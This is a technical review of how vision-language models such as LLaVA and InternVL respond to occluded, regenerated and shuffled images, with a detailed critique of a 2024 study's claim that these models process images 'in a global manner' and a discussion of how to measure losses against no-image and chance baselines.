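# Robustness of vision-language models to occlusion and synthesised images, and what it shows about their use of global image structure

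## How the models read an image, and the terms used for altered images

Vision-language models are language models that accept images as well as text, so they can answer questions about a photograph. To find out how much of the image an answer depends on, researchers alter the image and ask the question again. They may cover parts of it, which is called occlusion, or replace it with a synthesised image, which a generative model or a program has made or changed. Accuracy often falls by less than one would expect. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models*, took results of this kind as evidence that the models process images "in a global manner". That phrase can mean at least three different things, and an alteration that tests one of them may be useless for testing another. The point in the model at which the alteration happens also matters,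 so this section first describes how the models read an image.

### From pixels to answer

Most vision-language models have three parts that work in sequence. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, a projector converts those vectors into the kind of input the language model takes, and the language model writes the answer. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a good example, LLaVA-1.5, which was built from an existing encoder and language model. The model is old and weak by 2026 standards, but researchers still study its internals because every step is easy to follow.

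LLaVA-1.5 pads the image to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder, a version of CLIP (a network that learned to match pictures with their captions), cuts the square into patches 14 pixels on a side. For an image of height H and width W and a patch size P, the number of patches is

N = HW / P² = (336 × 336) / (14 × 14) = 576,

a grid of 24 by 24.

What happens to the patches next follows the design of the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced. The encoder flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, multiplies the list by a learned matrix, and adds a second learned vector that stands for the patch's place in the grid. Then come many layers of self-attention. In each layer every patch's vector yields a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a patch's query with the keys of all the patches,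 turns the results into weights that add up to one, and gives the patch a new vector built from the weighted sum of all the values:

weights = softmax(q·kᵀ / √D), output = weights × v,

where D is the length of the query and key vectors.

This formula does not include distance, so a patch in one corner can draw on a patch in the opposite corner as easily as on its neighbour. The only information about a patch's location comes from the position vector it was given at the start. These vectors carry no two-dimensional information before training, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby patches have similar position vectors, as do patches in the same row or column. They also found that in the lowest layers, some attention heads (parallel copies of the operation within a layer) attend to most of the image, while others attend mostly to nearby patches. The average attention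 distance increases with depth.

The projector of LLaVA-1.5 is a small two-layer network that treats each vector separately, so 576 vectors go in and 576 image tokens come out. The language model, Vicuna, receives these tokens as a single sequence, followed by the words of the question. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) explains that the encoder's attention runs in both directions, whereas each token in the language model can draw only on tokens that come before it. The question can therefore draw on the whole image, but the image tokens take nothing from the question.

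A line of 576 tokens has no rows or columns, so the model needs some other way to tell left from right or above from below. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to recover each token's row and column from its vector, layer by layer. Position is easy to recover in the encoder's early layers but has largely vanished by the final ones. It becomes recoverable again in the language model, peaking around layer 12 in the smaller LLaVA-1.5. Only the four corners of the image keep a strong positional signal through the projector, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues think the language model uses them to determine where each row ends. If so, the model rebuilds much of the layout from the order of the tokens, and shuffling the tokens destroys that order.

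InternVL-3.5, which Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, describe, keeps the same three parts but feeds them differently. It splits a large image into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and adds a small overview, the whole image shrunk to the size of one tile. The encoder turns each tile into 1,024 vectors, and the model then merges every block of two by two into one, which leaves 256 tokens. *VTCBench* (2025) gives a worked case: an image of 896 by 896 pixels makes four tiles and an overview, so 5 × 256 = 1,280 tokens. The tiling goes back to InternVL 1.5, which, according to *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (2024), used up to 12 tiles in training and could handle 40 in testing. (Wang and colleagues call a tile an "image patch". Here a patch is always the small square that the encoder starts from.)

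The encoder processes each tile separately, so information from different tiles isn't combined until it reaches the language model. Before then, only the overview combines information from the whole picture. Schaumlöffel and colleagues measured what each view contributes by overwriting the tokens that cover an object. Doing this in the overview alone lowered InternVL-3.5's accuracy at drawing a box around the object by 36.4 percentage points, from 72.6%, while doing it in the tiles alone lowered it by 9.7 points. For naming the object, the losses were much closer, at 9.5 and 6.6 points. Altering tokens in one view therefore leaves a usable copy of the object in the other, whereas painting over the object in the original image affects both. Some experimenters avoid this complication by switching tiling off. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) uses small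 pictures and gives InternVL-3.5 a single view of 256 tokens.

Other designs differ more from LLaVA-1.5. The recent Qwen-VL models take images of any size, encode position in two dimensions and also merge each two-by-two block of patches. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found that their token count grows substantially with the size of the input, while InternVL's changes little. A few models have no encoder. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) examines two of them, Fuyu and Gemma 4, which map patches almost directly to the language model's tokens. The discussion below of mixing in the encoder does not apply to models without one.

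### Removing pixels and removing tokens

By the end of the encoder, attention has mixed information across grid positions, so the vector at a given position describes more than the patch that started there, and some of that patch's content is also in other vectors. Blacking out the patch's pixels removes its content before attention can spread it. Deleting its token after the encoder leaves the content that has already spread to other vectors.

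Neo and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on photographs with one small object of interest. They collected 4,318 photographs and kept a photograph only if the model identified the object in the original and missed it once noise covered the object's pixels. Then they left the pixels unchanged and replaced the object's image tokens (about 13 on average) with an average token. The object disappeared from the model's description in only 33% of cases, rising to 72% when they also replaced the ring of adjacent tokens and 77% with a second ring. When they asked the model a yes/no question about whether the object was there, the corresponding figures were 15%, 51% and 64%.

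Hiding the pixels made the model fail every time (the selection of photographs guarantees that), while removing the tokens made it fail in a third of cases or fewer. The wider rings remove some real surroundings as well as leaked content, so leakage doesn't account for all of the jump from 33% to 72%. But leakage within the encoder is the natural explanation for most of the jump, and the leakage seems to be mostly local. Neo and colleagues themselves stress that the information is concentrated, because overwriting a similar number of tokens elsewhere did much less harm.

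Schaumlöffel and colleagues got a similar result with a stricter filter, which kept only objects that the models stopped reporting once an image-editing program had erased them. When the researchers overwrote an object's tokens, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 still named 19% of the objects, down from 58%. InternVL-3.5 named 33%, down from 83%, even though the overwriting covered the object in both the tiles and the overview.

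This matters for any study that drops tokens and reports that accuracy held up. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test. It concedes in a footnote that the remaining tokens may still carry content from the deleted ones, so it repeated the test on the images themselves. *SpurLens* (2025) uses a method between deleting tokens and editing the image. It drops an object's patches, together with their position information, just as they enter Qwen2-VL's encoder. The patches' content has not yet spread to other patches, and the picture contains no black shape, which would have edges and an outline that the encoder processes like any other part of the image.

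### Kinds of occlusion and kinds of synthesised image

The simplest form of occlusion blanks out patches scattered over the image. Lee and colleagues set the pixels in each patch to zero, choosing patches at random, from the parts that a separate vision model marked as salient, or from the background. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) also cover a block in the centre of the image or lay a regular grid over it. Random and grid patterns usually leave part of every large object visible, and the correct answer to the question doesn't change.

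Masking a single object is a more targeted test. Lan and colleagues use a language model to identify the object that the question is about, a detector to find it in the image, and a segmentation model to trace its outline. They then black out either the object's pixels or the whole rectangle around it. A mask that follows the outline of a baseball glove leaves a black shape like a baseball glove, whereas the rectangle removes the silhouette, along with some of the surroundings.

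In a natural occlusion, one object in the scene hides part of another, as when a parked van hides half of a bicycle. No pixels are missing, and the van's edge shows where the visible part of the bicycle stops, so a viewer can infer that the rest continues behind the van. Psychologists call this inference amodal completion. Blank patches give no such cue, so a model's score on images masked with black squares is weak evidence of how well it handles natural occlusion.

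Synthesised images differ in how much of an original they keep. A regenerated image keeps only what fits into a caption. Lee and colleagues had one model write a caption for each test image and an image generator draw a new picture from the caption, then asked the original question about the new picture. The generator had to make up whatever the caption left out, such as the exact heights of the bars in a chart. An edited image keeps everything except one chosen part. The editing program may erase an object and fill the gap with plausible background, as Schaumlöffel and colleagues did, or replace the object with an unrelated one, as Lan and colleagues did. An image composed from scratch has no original. A program or a generator lays out the scene to a specification, so the experimenter knows the right answer in advance and can build arrangements that photographs rarely contain. However, there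 is no photograph of the same scene to test the model on for comparison, so an odd result may come from the drawing style rather than the arrangement.

### Three senses of "global"

In a photograph of a kitchen, a kettle stands to the left of a toaster on the worktop, with a sink, a hob and some cupboards around them. If a model correctly answers that there is a kettle in the picture, it could have reached that answer by global processing in any of three senses.

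Aggregation means that the model gathers evidence from all parts of the image, regardless of their position. A bit of spout and a bit of handle each count towards "kettle" wherever they appear. Scene context means that the model recognises the kind of scene and answers from what such scenes usually contain, for instance answering "kettle" because the image shows a kitchen. Configuration means that the model uses the arrangement of the parts, for instance that the spout and the handle are on opposite sides of one body, or that the kettle is left of the toaster.

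Each sense predicts something different when an experimenter covers scattered patches, shuffles the patches, or replaces the kettle with a football.

| What the model relies on | Scattered patches covered | Patches shuffled | Kettle replaced with a football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Gradual loss, more or less in step with the evidence removed | Little loss, as long as each piece is recognisable by itself | "Is there a kettle?" now gets "no" |
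| Scene context | Little loss until the room no longer looks like a kitchen | Little loss, since a jumbled kitchen still looks like one | "Is there a kettle?" still gets "yes" |
| Configuration | Gradual loss while the layout can still be made out, steep loss after that | Heavy loss on questions about shape or position | "What is left of the toaster?" now gets "a football" |

Covering patches is the weakest of these tests, because under all three senses a model should tolerate a fair amount of it. Shuffling separates configuration from the other two senses, and the swap reveals the use of scene context. A model that ignores the picture and answers from the language prior (what the question's wording and general knowledge suggest) would give the same answers under all three alterations. Robustness alone therefore cannot establish that the model used the image.

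Two cautions apply to the shuffling column. Very small pieces break up the spout and the handle, so aggregation also predicts a loss. Shuffling also cannot show whether a model uses configuration if the question can be answered without the layout. A model may still answer "Is there a kettle?" correctly after shuffling, even if it uses configuration when asked about left and right.

Papers on model design use "global" in another way. Liu and colleagues describe a high-resolution variant of LLaVA-1.5 that receives a shrunken copy of the whole image for "global context", and Schaumlöffel and colleagues call InternVL's overview the "global view". Both terms describe the model's input, so they don't establish which of the three kinds of information the model extracts from it.

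### Measuring a loss

Suppose a model's accuracy falls by five points when half of the image is black. Whether that is a little or a lot depends on how many points the image was contributing in the first place. The no-image baseline is the accuracy on the same questions when the experimenter withholds the image. From it Saxena and colleagues define two quantities:

visual gain = accuracy with the intact image − no-image baseline

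relative corruption error = (accuracy with the intact image − accuracy with the altered image) / visual gain × 100%

A relative corruption error of 0% means that the model does as well on the altered image as on the intact one, and 100% means that it does only as well as it would with no image. Above 100%, it does worse than with no image. The figure is negative when the model does better on the altered image than on the intact one.

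The correction makes a large difference for Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models that Saxena and colleagues tested. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the image, it scored 90.2% with images and 42.0% without, a visual gain of 48.2 points. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level problems, it scored 35.2% and 23.8%, a gain of 11.4 points. A five-point loss would therefore take away about 10% of the visual gain on MMBench and about 44% on MMMU-Pro, and these percentages are the relative corruption errors.

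Relative corruption error is divided by the visual gain, so it is less reliable when that gain is small. The smallest gain in their results is 7.1 points on a sample of 532 questions, or about 38 questions. If four answers flip by chance, the relative corruption error moves by more than ten percentage points. With gains that small, a modest positive or negative value is hard to tell from noise.

The chance level is the accuracy of random guessing: 50% for yes/no questions, 25% with four options and 10% with ten. The no-image baseline is a different measure, but on some tests the two are nearly equal. Lan and colleagues found that all seven of their models dropped to near chance without the image on three widely used benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, where each question has ten options, Qwen3-VL-8B scores 23.8% without images, more than double the chance level, because of its language prior.

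Chance also limits how far a score is likely to fall. On yes/no questions, where guessing gets 50%, a model that drops from 60% to 57% after the alteration has lost three of its ten points above chance. A model that starts at 51% will look robust because it has only one such point to lose. A common remedy is to rescale scores as (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as one. The chance level depends on the number of answer options, and Zhao and colleagues use the actual number for each question when they normalise.

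All of these measures are valid only if the alteration leaves the right answer unchanged. Scattering blank patches over the kitchen doesn't change the answer, but replacing the kettle with a football does, so a model that keeps its old answer is then wrong. For object masks and swaps, Lan and colleagues therefore take only questions whose original answer was "yes" and report how often the model still answers "yes", a figure that should ideally be zero after a swap.

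## The 2024 study of LLaVA models: dropped patches, regenerated images and shuffled tokens

In a preprint released in October 2024, Lee and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST and the company NAVER Cloud claimed that vision-language models process images "in a global manner". They tested three LLaVA models on ten benchmarks while altering either the images or the image tokens. The oldest, LLaVA-1.5, passes 576 image tokens to its language model. LLaVA-NeXT has a similar design but takes images at up to four times the resolution. LLaVA-OneVision has a different encoder and language model, produces 729 tokens at its base resolution and was trained on much more data. All three are far behind current models, so their scores don't show what a model can do today. The tests are still worth examining closely, partly because the weakest model often appeared the most robust.

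LLaVA models use a vision transformer to encode images. Earlier experiments had found that vision transformers are robust to missing and shuffled patches, so Lee's group wanted to know whether a language model attached to one would be equally robust.

### Vision transformers and missing patches

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, tested image classifiers, which have the simpler job of naming the main object in a photograph. The photographs came from ImageNet, where a classifier must choose among 1,000 categories. The researchers cut each photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and blacked some out. With a random half of the patches gone, DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, still named 70% of the objects correctly. ResNet50, a convolutional network of about the same size, got 0.1% right, the rate expected from random guessing. DeiT-B,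 a larger transformer, was right 37% of the time even with 90% of the patches black.

The researchers also removed patches selectively, using a separate network, DINO, to rank them by how much of the foreground they carried and then blacking out either the top or the bottom of the ranking. The vision transformers were robust to both. The percentages in these two versions are shares of foreground information, not of area, and half of the foreground information in a photograph may be in a tenth of its pixels.

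The black patches had a surprisingly small effect on the vision transformer's internal features. DeiT-B predicts the image's category from an extra vector called the class token. With half of the patches black, this token still had a correlation of 0.77 with the one produced for the intact photograph, compared with 0.13 for the corresponding features of ResNet50. The transformer's first layers attended to the whole image, including the black areas, while later layers concentrated on the remaining patches. Naseer and colleagues attribute the robustness to this ability to redirect attention according to what is in the image.

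A rival explanation was that a classifier might use the position vectors to work out where the surviving patches belong, and fill in the rest of the object from there. Naseer and colleagues tested this by shuffling the patches. The DeiT models kept more of their accuracy than the convolutional networks did, and a transformer with no position vectors still classified reasonably well and tolerated shuffling even better. The researchers concluded that the models do not "recover" the global context of an image from the order of its patches.

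In that passage, "global" refers to the layout of the image, which this report calls configuration, and tolerance of shuffling counts as evidence that the classifiers make little use of that layout. Three years later, Lee and colleagues found similar tolerance in LLaVA but took it as evidence that the models do process images globally, using the word in a nearly opposite sense.

ImageNet is also an easy test of robustness to occlusion, because the model only has to name the main object, and an ear, a paw or a patch of fur may be enough to identify a dog. Vision-language models are asked questions that depend on one small detail, or on how two details relate, so robustness on ImageNet is limited evidence of robustness elsewhere.

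### Black patches over diagrams

Lee and colleagues first repeated the ImageNet comparison and got the same result, with several vision transformers well ahead of ResNet-50. Then they applied random, salient and non-salient patch dropping to the images that the LLaVA models receive. They highlight the result on AI2D, a set of multiple-choice questions about science diagrams, where the models could still give correct answers "to some extent" with 50% to 70% of the patches missing. They plot the scores as curves and don't give numbers for the losses in the text.

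They call this surprising because the diagrams contain a lot of text. If a printed label spans three patches, dropping half of all patches at random leaves it intact one time in eight, and dropping 70% leaves it intact about one time in 37. A model that still answers correctly is therefore mostly relying on fragments of labels, the drawing, or something other than the image.

Several features of AI2D could help a model keep its score when patches are dropped. Much of a textbook diagram is empty background, so many of the dropped patches were blank. A model can also give a plausible answer to a question about what eats grass in a food web without seeing the diagram. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) had already found that many questions in popular benchmarks do not need the image. Guessing alone earns about 25% when a question has four options. The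 scores on intact AI2D images were 53.3% for LLaVA-1.5, 64.0% for LLaVA-NeXT and 81.3% for LLaVA-OneVision, so guessing could account for nearly half of LLaVA-1.5's score.

Lee and colleagues also raise the possibility of selection bias, meaning that a model may favour a particular option, such as the first, whatever the question. They leave this for future work, but later studies suggest that the concern was justified for LLaVA models in particular. In *VisioMath* (2025), a benchmark of figure-based mathematical problems, LLaVA-OneVision-7B did worse than random guessing overall. On the problems with no picture in the question itself, it was right 79.1% of the time when the correct option was A and 1.6% of the time when it was D. LLaVA-1.5 favoured D, though less strongly. The problem also extends beyond older LLaVA models. In *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, Wei, Liao and colleagues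 tested fourteen models on three other benchmarks and found that their predictions were sensitive to the order of the options.

However, selection bias cannot account for all of the robustness. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that always answers A scores 25%, the same as random guessing. The bias would therefore explain accuracy that levels off near 25%, but accuracy well above that must come from surviving visual evidence or a helpful language prior. Telling these apart would require a no-image baseline for the same questions, which the discussion of occlusion does not include. Without it, the AI2D result is equally compatible with aggregation and with a model that hardly uses the diagram.

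### Regenerated images

For the regenerated images, LLaVA-OneVision wrote the captions and SDXL-Lightning, a fast image generator, drew the new pictures from them.

Lee and colleagues did this for two benchmarks. MMVP, from *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), consists of 150 pairs of images that CLIP has trouble telling apart although they differ in some plain detail. A typical question is whether a dog faces left or right, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both images in the pair. The other benchmark, *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), contains 6,141 mathematical problems, each with a picture such as a chart, a geometry diagram, a function plot or a photograph. About 45% have no answer options, so the model has to produce a number itself.

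This test included a fourth model, Meteor, which was trained on worked explanations as well as answers. The last column shows how often each model answered "1" to questions without options. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MMVP, original | MMVP, regenerated | MathVista, original | MathVista, regenerated | Answers of "1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 34.7 | 20.7 | 24.7 | 22.9 | 81.0 |
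| LLaVA-NeXT | 36.7 | 16.7 | 32.0 | 27.7 | 50.0 |
| Meteor | 51.3 | 35.3 | 52.1 | 31.4 | 9.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60.7 | 37.3 | 61.8 | 37.0 | 12.0 |

In their introduction, Lee and colleagues cite LLaVA-1.5's 1.8-point loss on MathVista as a sign that the models handle synthesised images effectively. The rest of the table does not support this, since Meteor lost 20.7 points on MathVista and LLaVA-OneVision lost 24.8.

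We should not want a model to do well on regenerated charts. Their bars are made up, but the answer key still refers to the original chart, so a model that read the new chart perfectly would get most such questions wrong. We should expect large losses from models that use the picture, so the small loss needs explaining.

The obvious explanation is that LLaVA-1.5 was getting almost nothing from the original MathVista pictures. *All in an Aggregated Image for In-Image Learning* (2024) lists baselines for the 1,000 MathVista problems that researchers normally test on. These are almost certainly the problems used here, since Lu and colleagues keep the answers to the others private. Guessing the most frequent answer scores 26.3%. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude-2, which received only the text of the problems, scored 23.5%, 26.1% and 26.4%. LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7% with the original pictures, no better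 than guessing the most frequent answer, so replacing the pictures could hardly lower its score.

The frequent answer "1" fits this account. Lee and colleagues found that when models answered correctly with regenerated images, the answer was often "No" for questions with options and "1" for questions without them. Many of these questions asked for the smallest value in a chart, and "1" is a sensible guess for that even without seeing the chart. It is not entirely clear whether the 81% refers to all questions without options or only to those LLaVA-1.5 got right, but either way most of the model's answers were a stock response.

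The 81% figure comes from an analysis of the regenerated pictures, so it doesn't rule out the possibility that LLaVA-1.5 reads the original charts properly and answers "1" only when a chart is unreadable. The comparison with the text-only baselines makes this unlikely, because a model that read the original charts properly should have beaten 26.3%.

If this account is right, the other three models should look much more alike when each model's loss is measured as a share of what the images contributed. The study doesn't give a no-image baseline for any of them, so the best available substitute is the 26.3% from frequent answers. Using that baseline, the images added 5.7 points for LLaVA-NeXT, 25.8 for Meteor and 35.5 for LLaVA-OneVision. Regenerating the images removed 75%, 80% and 70% of those gains, respectively. LLaVA-NeXT looks nearly five times as robust as Meteor in raw points, but the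 two are about equal by this measure.

The stand-in baseline is crude and probably too low for the stronger models. Lee and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems without pictures, and found that those better at visual mathematics did better here too. A model that reasons well from text alone would also guess better on MathVista without the picture. But a higher baseline would only increase the share of the visual gain that is lost, because the gain itself would be smaller.

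Lee and colleagues partly recognise this. They take the rarity of "1" in the answers of Meteor and LLaVA-OneVision as a sign that these models interpret images effectively, and they say that models can solve some problems without seeing the image. But the more general statement about robustness does not follow, because it rests on the one model that had no performance to lose.

MMVP provides a check because the language prior doesn't help there. The two images in a pair typically share one question with opposite answers, so a model that ignored the images would answer the same way twice and get no credit. All four models lost between 14 and 23 points. LLaVA-1.5 lost 40% of its original score, LLaVA-NeXT 55%, Meteor 31% and LLaVA-OneVision 38%, so LLaVA-1.5 was not unusually robust here. It does use images when it can, and its apparent robustness on MathVista is due to that benchmark.

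The MMVP scores also show how much detail a caption drops. The regenerated MMVP images were fairly close to the originals by CLIP similarity (0.84, compared with 0.61 for MathVista), but the benchmark tests differences that CLIP misses. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT fell below 25%, the score expected from a coin toss for each image. This is probably because two nearly identical photographs yield nearly identical captions, which lead to similar regenerated images and the same answer for both.

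### Shuffled image tokens

The statement that the models work "in a global manner" rests mostly on a third test, and the argument for it has two steps. The first is that each image token describes only its own region. Lee and colleagues divided the 576 tokens of LLaVA-1.5 into groups of neighbours, gave the language model one group at a time and computed what they call the patch information loss:

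patch information loss = (score with all tokens − score with one group) / score with all tokens.

Some groups of tokens gave much better results than others, and groups from the centre of the image did better than those from the edges. If every token summarised the whole image, it should not matter which group the model received, so some of the information must be local.

However, the measure has a narrow range. On MMStar, a benchmark of four-option questions, LLaVA-1.5 scores 34.2% with all of its tokens. With a group of tokens that held no information, it would still score about 25% by guessing, a patch information loss of only 27%. Differences between groups have to fit within that range, so noise is a serious concern. A token that holds local information may also contain information that leaked in from other patches.

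In the second step, Lee and colleagues shuffled the tokens at random after the projector and before the language model, and repeated this five times. They reasoned that if the order of the tokens mattered, accuracy would fall sharply. These are the scores before and after shuffling:

| Benchmark | What it asks about | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | Small visual details, in pairs | 34.7 → 36.0 | 36.7 → 37.3 | 60.7 → 59.3 |
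| Q-Bench | Blur, colour and other qualities of the image | 59.7 → 59.6 | 63.6 → 62.5 | 77.3 → 77.0 |
| MME | Yes/no questions on perception and reasoning | 1850.1 → 1874.6 | 1874.4 → 1890.2 | 1982.5 → 1964.3 |
| MMStar | Questions chosen because they need the image | 34.2 → 33.3 | 37.8 → 36.9 | 59.9 → 54.9 |
| MM-Vet | Open questions that combine several skills | 31.5 → 30.4 | 43.5 → 43.4 | 57.8 → 47.6 |
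| LLaVA-W | Open questions and descriptions | 67.5 → 66.2 | 75.5 → 75.8 | 87.4 → 82.3 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with pictures | 24.7 → 21.2 | 32.0 → 21.7 | 61.8 → 53.5 |
| SQA-IMG | School science | 65.6 → 65.4 | 62.1 → 62.1 | 94.0 → 89.2 |
| ChartQA | Charts | 16.9 → 14.1 | 66.1 → 34.6 | 93.5 → 58.3 |
| AI2D | Science diagrams | 53.3 → 52.7 | 64.0 → 64.0 | 81.3 → 75.6 |

Lee and colleagues report average losses of 0.59 for LLaVA-1.5, 2.71 for LLaVA-NeXT and 9.40 for LLaVA-OneVision, and describe the first two models as staying within a range of 0 to 2%. These averages are not meaningful. MME adds up points from 14 subtasks, and the models score nearly 2,000 on it, while the other nine benchmarks run from 0 to 100. A gain of 15.8 points on MME is a change of less than 1%, but in the average for LLaVA-NeXT it cancels half of a 31.5-point loss on ChartQA. For LLaVA-1.5 the same arithmetic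 gives an average gain of 1.5 points, so it is unclear where the reported loss of 0.59 comes from. (The introduction to the paper has yet another figure, 0.19.)

Over the nine benchmarks that share a scale, the mean losses are about 1.0 points for LLaVA-1.5, 4.8 for LLaVA-NeXT and 8.4 for LLaVA-OneVision.

The most informative result, which those means hide, is on ChartQA, where LLaVA-NeXT lost 31.5 points and LLaVA-OneVision lost 35.3, or 48% and 38% of their original scores. To read a bar chart, a model has to match a label on the axis with the bar above it, and the two are in different tokens. Once the tokens are shuffled, the model may still have both pieces of information but be unable to match them. LLaVA-1.5, the weakest model, lost only 2.8 points. As with the regenerated images, it appears robust because its original score was low, in this case 16.9%.

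Lee and colleagues appear to link LLaVA-OneVision's larger losses to its higher token count, 729 instead of 576. That explanation fits LLaVA-NeXT poorly. Its higher resolution gives it more tokens than LLaVA-1.5, but shuffling hurt it clearly more than LLaVA-1.5 on only two of the ten benchmarks, MathVista and ChartQA.

 

A simpler explanation is that the stronger models lost most where they had learned to use the layout. Oddly, LLaVA-NeXT's scores on SQA-IMG and AI2D did not change, to two decimal places. Even a model insensitive to order would normally change a few answers, so those two runs may have been faulty.

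On the other benchmarks the losses are small, and MMVP again rules out the explanation that the models were ignoring the image. LLaVA-OneVision still got 59.3% of the pairs right after shuffling, which it could not have done from the questions alone. But the encoder processed every image with its layout intact, before the tokens were shuffled. A token from a dog's head may therefore already encode that the dog faces left, and it keeps that information wherever it is moved in the sequence. The test shows that the language model can often do without the order of the tokens, but not whether the encoder used the arrangement of the patches.

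Lee and colleagues suggest that training is responsible, because the training signal comes mainly from the text of the answers. They also think their finding may explain the success of "pixel shuffling" in the InternVL models, but that operation merges neighbouring vectors in a fixed two-by-two pattern and has little to do with tolerance of random order. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) also reports small losses from shuffling the tokens of LLaVA-1.5, and calls this a "bag-of-tokens" tendency. That is a better description than "global", because a bag has no layout.

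### Shuffled pieces of the image

In a separate test, Lee and colleagues shuffled the image itself. They cut it into grids of 2 by 2, 4 by 4, 8 by 8 and 14 by 14 pieces, rearranged the pieces at random and gave the result to the encoder. This is the more direct test of configuration because the encoder never sees the original layout. They used the benchmarks MMVP, MM-Vet, MathVista and AI2D.

LLaVA-OneVision was sensitive to the shuffling on MathVista and AI2D, but LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT were not, and their losses on MathVista were minimal. Lee and colleagues note that this differs from the ImageNet results of Naseer and colleagues. They attribute the difference to the images, since charts and diagrams depend on their structure in a way that photographs of single objects do not. That explanation seems right for LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-1.5, however, scored at chance on MathVista with unaltered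 images, so altering them could not have revealed much.

The effect of shuffling also depends on the size of the pieces. Cutting a chart into four leaves most of its labels legible and breaks only the long-range layout, whereas cutting it into 196 also breaks up words and digits. A drop in performance with the finest grid may therefore come from illegible text rather than the lost arrangement. It may also matter whether the pieces line up with the encoder's patches. In the ImageNet experiments, accuracy peaked when the pieces matched the patches, because each patch then kept its content and only changed places. LLaVA-1.5 uses a grid of 24 by 24 patches. If the shuffled image fills the square, dividing it into 2, 4 or 8 pieces a side keeps the patches whole, but dividing it into 14 a side cuts through them.

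### Which sense of "global" the tests support

Aggregation has the best support, and most of it comes from the shuffled tokens. On questions about photographs, the language model can collect what it needs from tokens in any order. It does not weight all parts equally, though. In another test, Lee and colleagues added noise to one group of LLaVA-1.5's tokens at a time and measured

importance = (original score − best score with noise) / original score × 100,

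taking the best of ten random draws of noise. On MM-Vet the central groups mattered most, and those at the edges hardly at all. People tend to put the subject of a photograph in the middle, so this may reflect where the evidence lies and not a fixed preference of the model.

The same method, applied layer by layer, suggested that image tokens matter more than text tokens up to about the eighth layer of the language model, and text tokens matter more after that. Lee and colleagues interpret the early layers as a stage of global image perception. Another possible explanation is that the relevant information has by then moved from the image tokens to the question's tokens. This would happen whether the model had gathered evidence from the whole picture or from one corner.

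The patch-dropping results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the encoder's abilities do not always carry over to the complete model. In Lee and colleagues' own tests on seven image classification sets, the CLIP encoder averaged 67.4%, while LLaVA-1.5, which is built on that encoder, averaged 38.2%. If the complete model loses that much of the encoder's ability to recognise objects, it may also lose the encoder's robustness to occlusion. Only a test of the complete model with a no-image baseline can settle this.

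The evidence on spatial arrangement goes against the headline claim. The models that could read charts lost a third to a half of their chart scores when the tokens were shuffled, and the strongest model did worse when the pieces of a diagram were rearranged. These models use spatial arrangement, at least for questions that depend on it.

None of the tests isolates the effect of scene context. Regenerated images come closest, because a caption usually preserves the kind of scene but loses the details. However, the questions in MMVP and MathVista are about those details. A better test would be to ask a model whether a regenerated kitchen contains a kettle when the generator had not drawn one.

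## Scrambling the order of patches and image tokens

In the 2024 tests of the LLaVA models, shuffling the image tokens reduced performance only slightly on most benchmarks but substantially on charts. Later studies repeated the shuffle on tasks that depend on layout to different degrees. In one, models could still name the objects in a photograph after a shuffle but had almost completely lost the ability to locate them. Knowing what information a shuffle removes and what it leaves in the tokens helps to interpret these results.

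### What a shuffle removes

A pixel shuffle rearranges pieces of the picture before the encoder runs. *Directed-Tokens* (2025), for example, shuffles individual patches and trains the model to predict their order. Each patch keeps its pixels, but it gets the position vector of its new place and has different neighbours. If the outline of a kettle ran through ten patches, the encoder now receives ten disconnected pieces of it, and any feature that depends on the whole outline may never form.

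A token shuffle takes place after the encoder has joined up the kettle's outline. It changes the order of the vectors that describe the outline but not their values.

The language model is sensitive to the positions of image tokens in two ways. Vicuna, like most recent language models, uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so attention scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. Each token can also attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so shuffling changes which image tokens can draw on which. Without these two effects, order would make no difference, because the output of attention is a weighted sum, which is the same in any order. Attention therefore has some built-in tolerance of shuffling.

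### Position stored inside the tokens

A model can still locate objects after losing the order of its image tokens if the tokens themselves encode their positions. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found that the tokens encode position in several recent models. The researchers drew three coloured squares in a row or column and trained a simple classifier to predict which of the three places a square occupied, using the square's tokens just after the projector. The classifier was almost perfect on new images. When they applied it to the empty background, its predictions formed stripes, with the blank areas above and below the left-hand square also classified as "left".

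The researchers then made the position stored in the tokens conflict with the order of the sequence. They put tokens from the right-hand side of one image into the left-hand places of another, and vice versa, choosing the images so that the colour in each place stayed the same. For a question such as "What colour is the square to the left of the green one?", the order of the sequence still gave the right answer, but the stored positions gave the opposite one. Swapping only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the model's answer, but when the researchers swapped the whole strips, including the background, Qwen2-VL-7B switched to the wrong square. It was using the position stored in the tokens, and much of that information was in the background.

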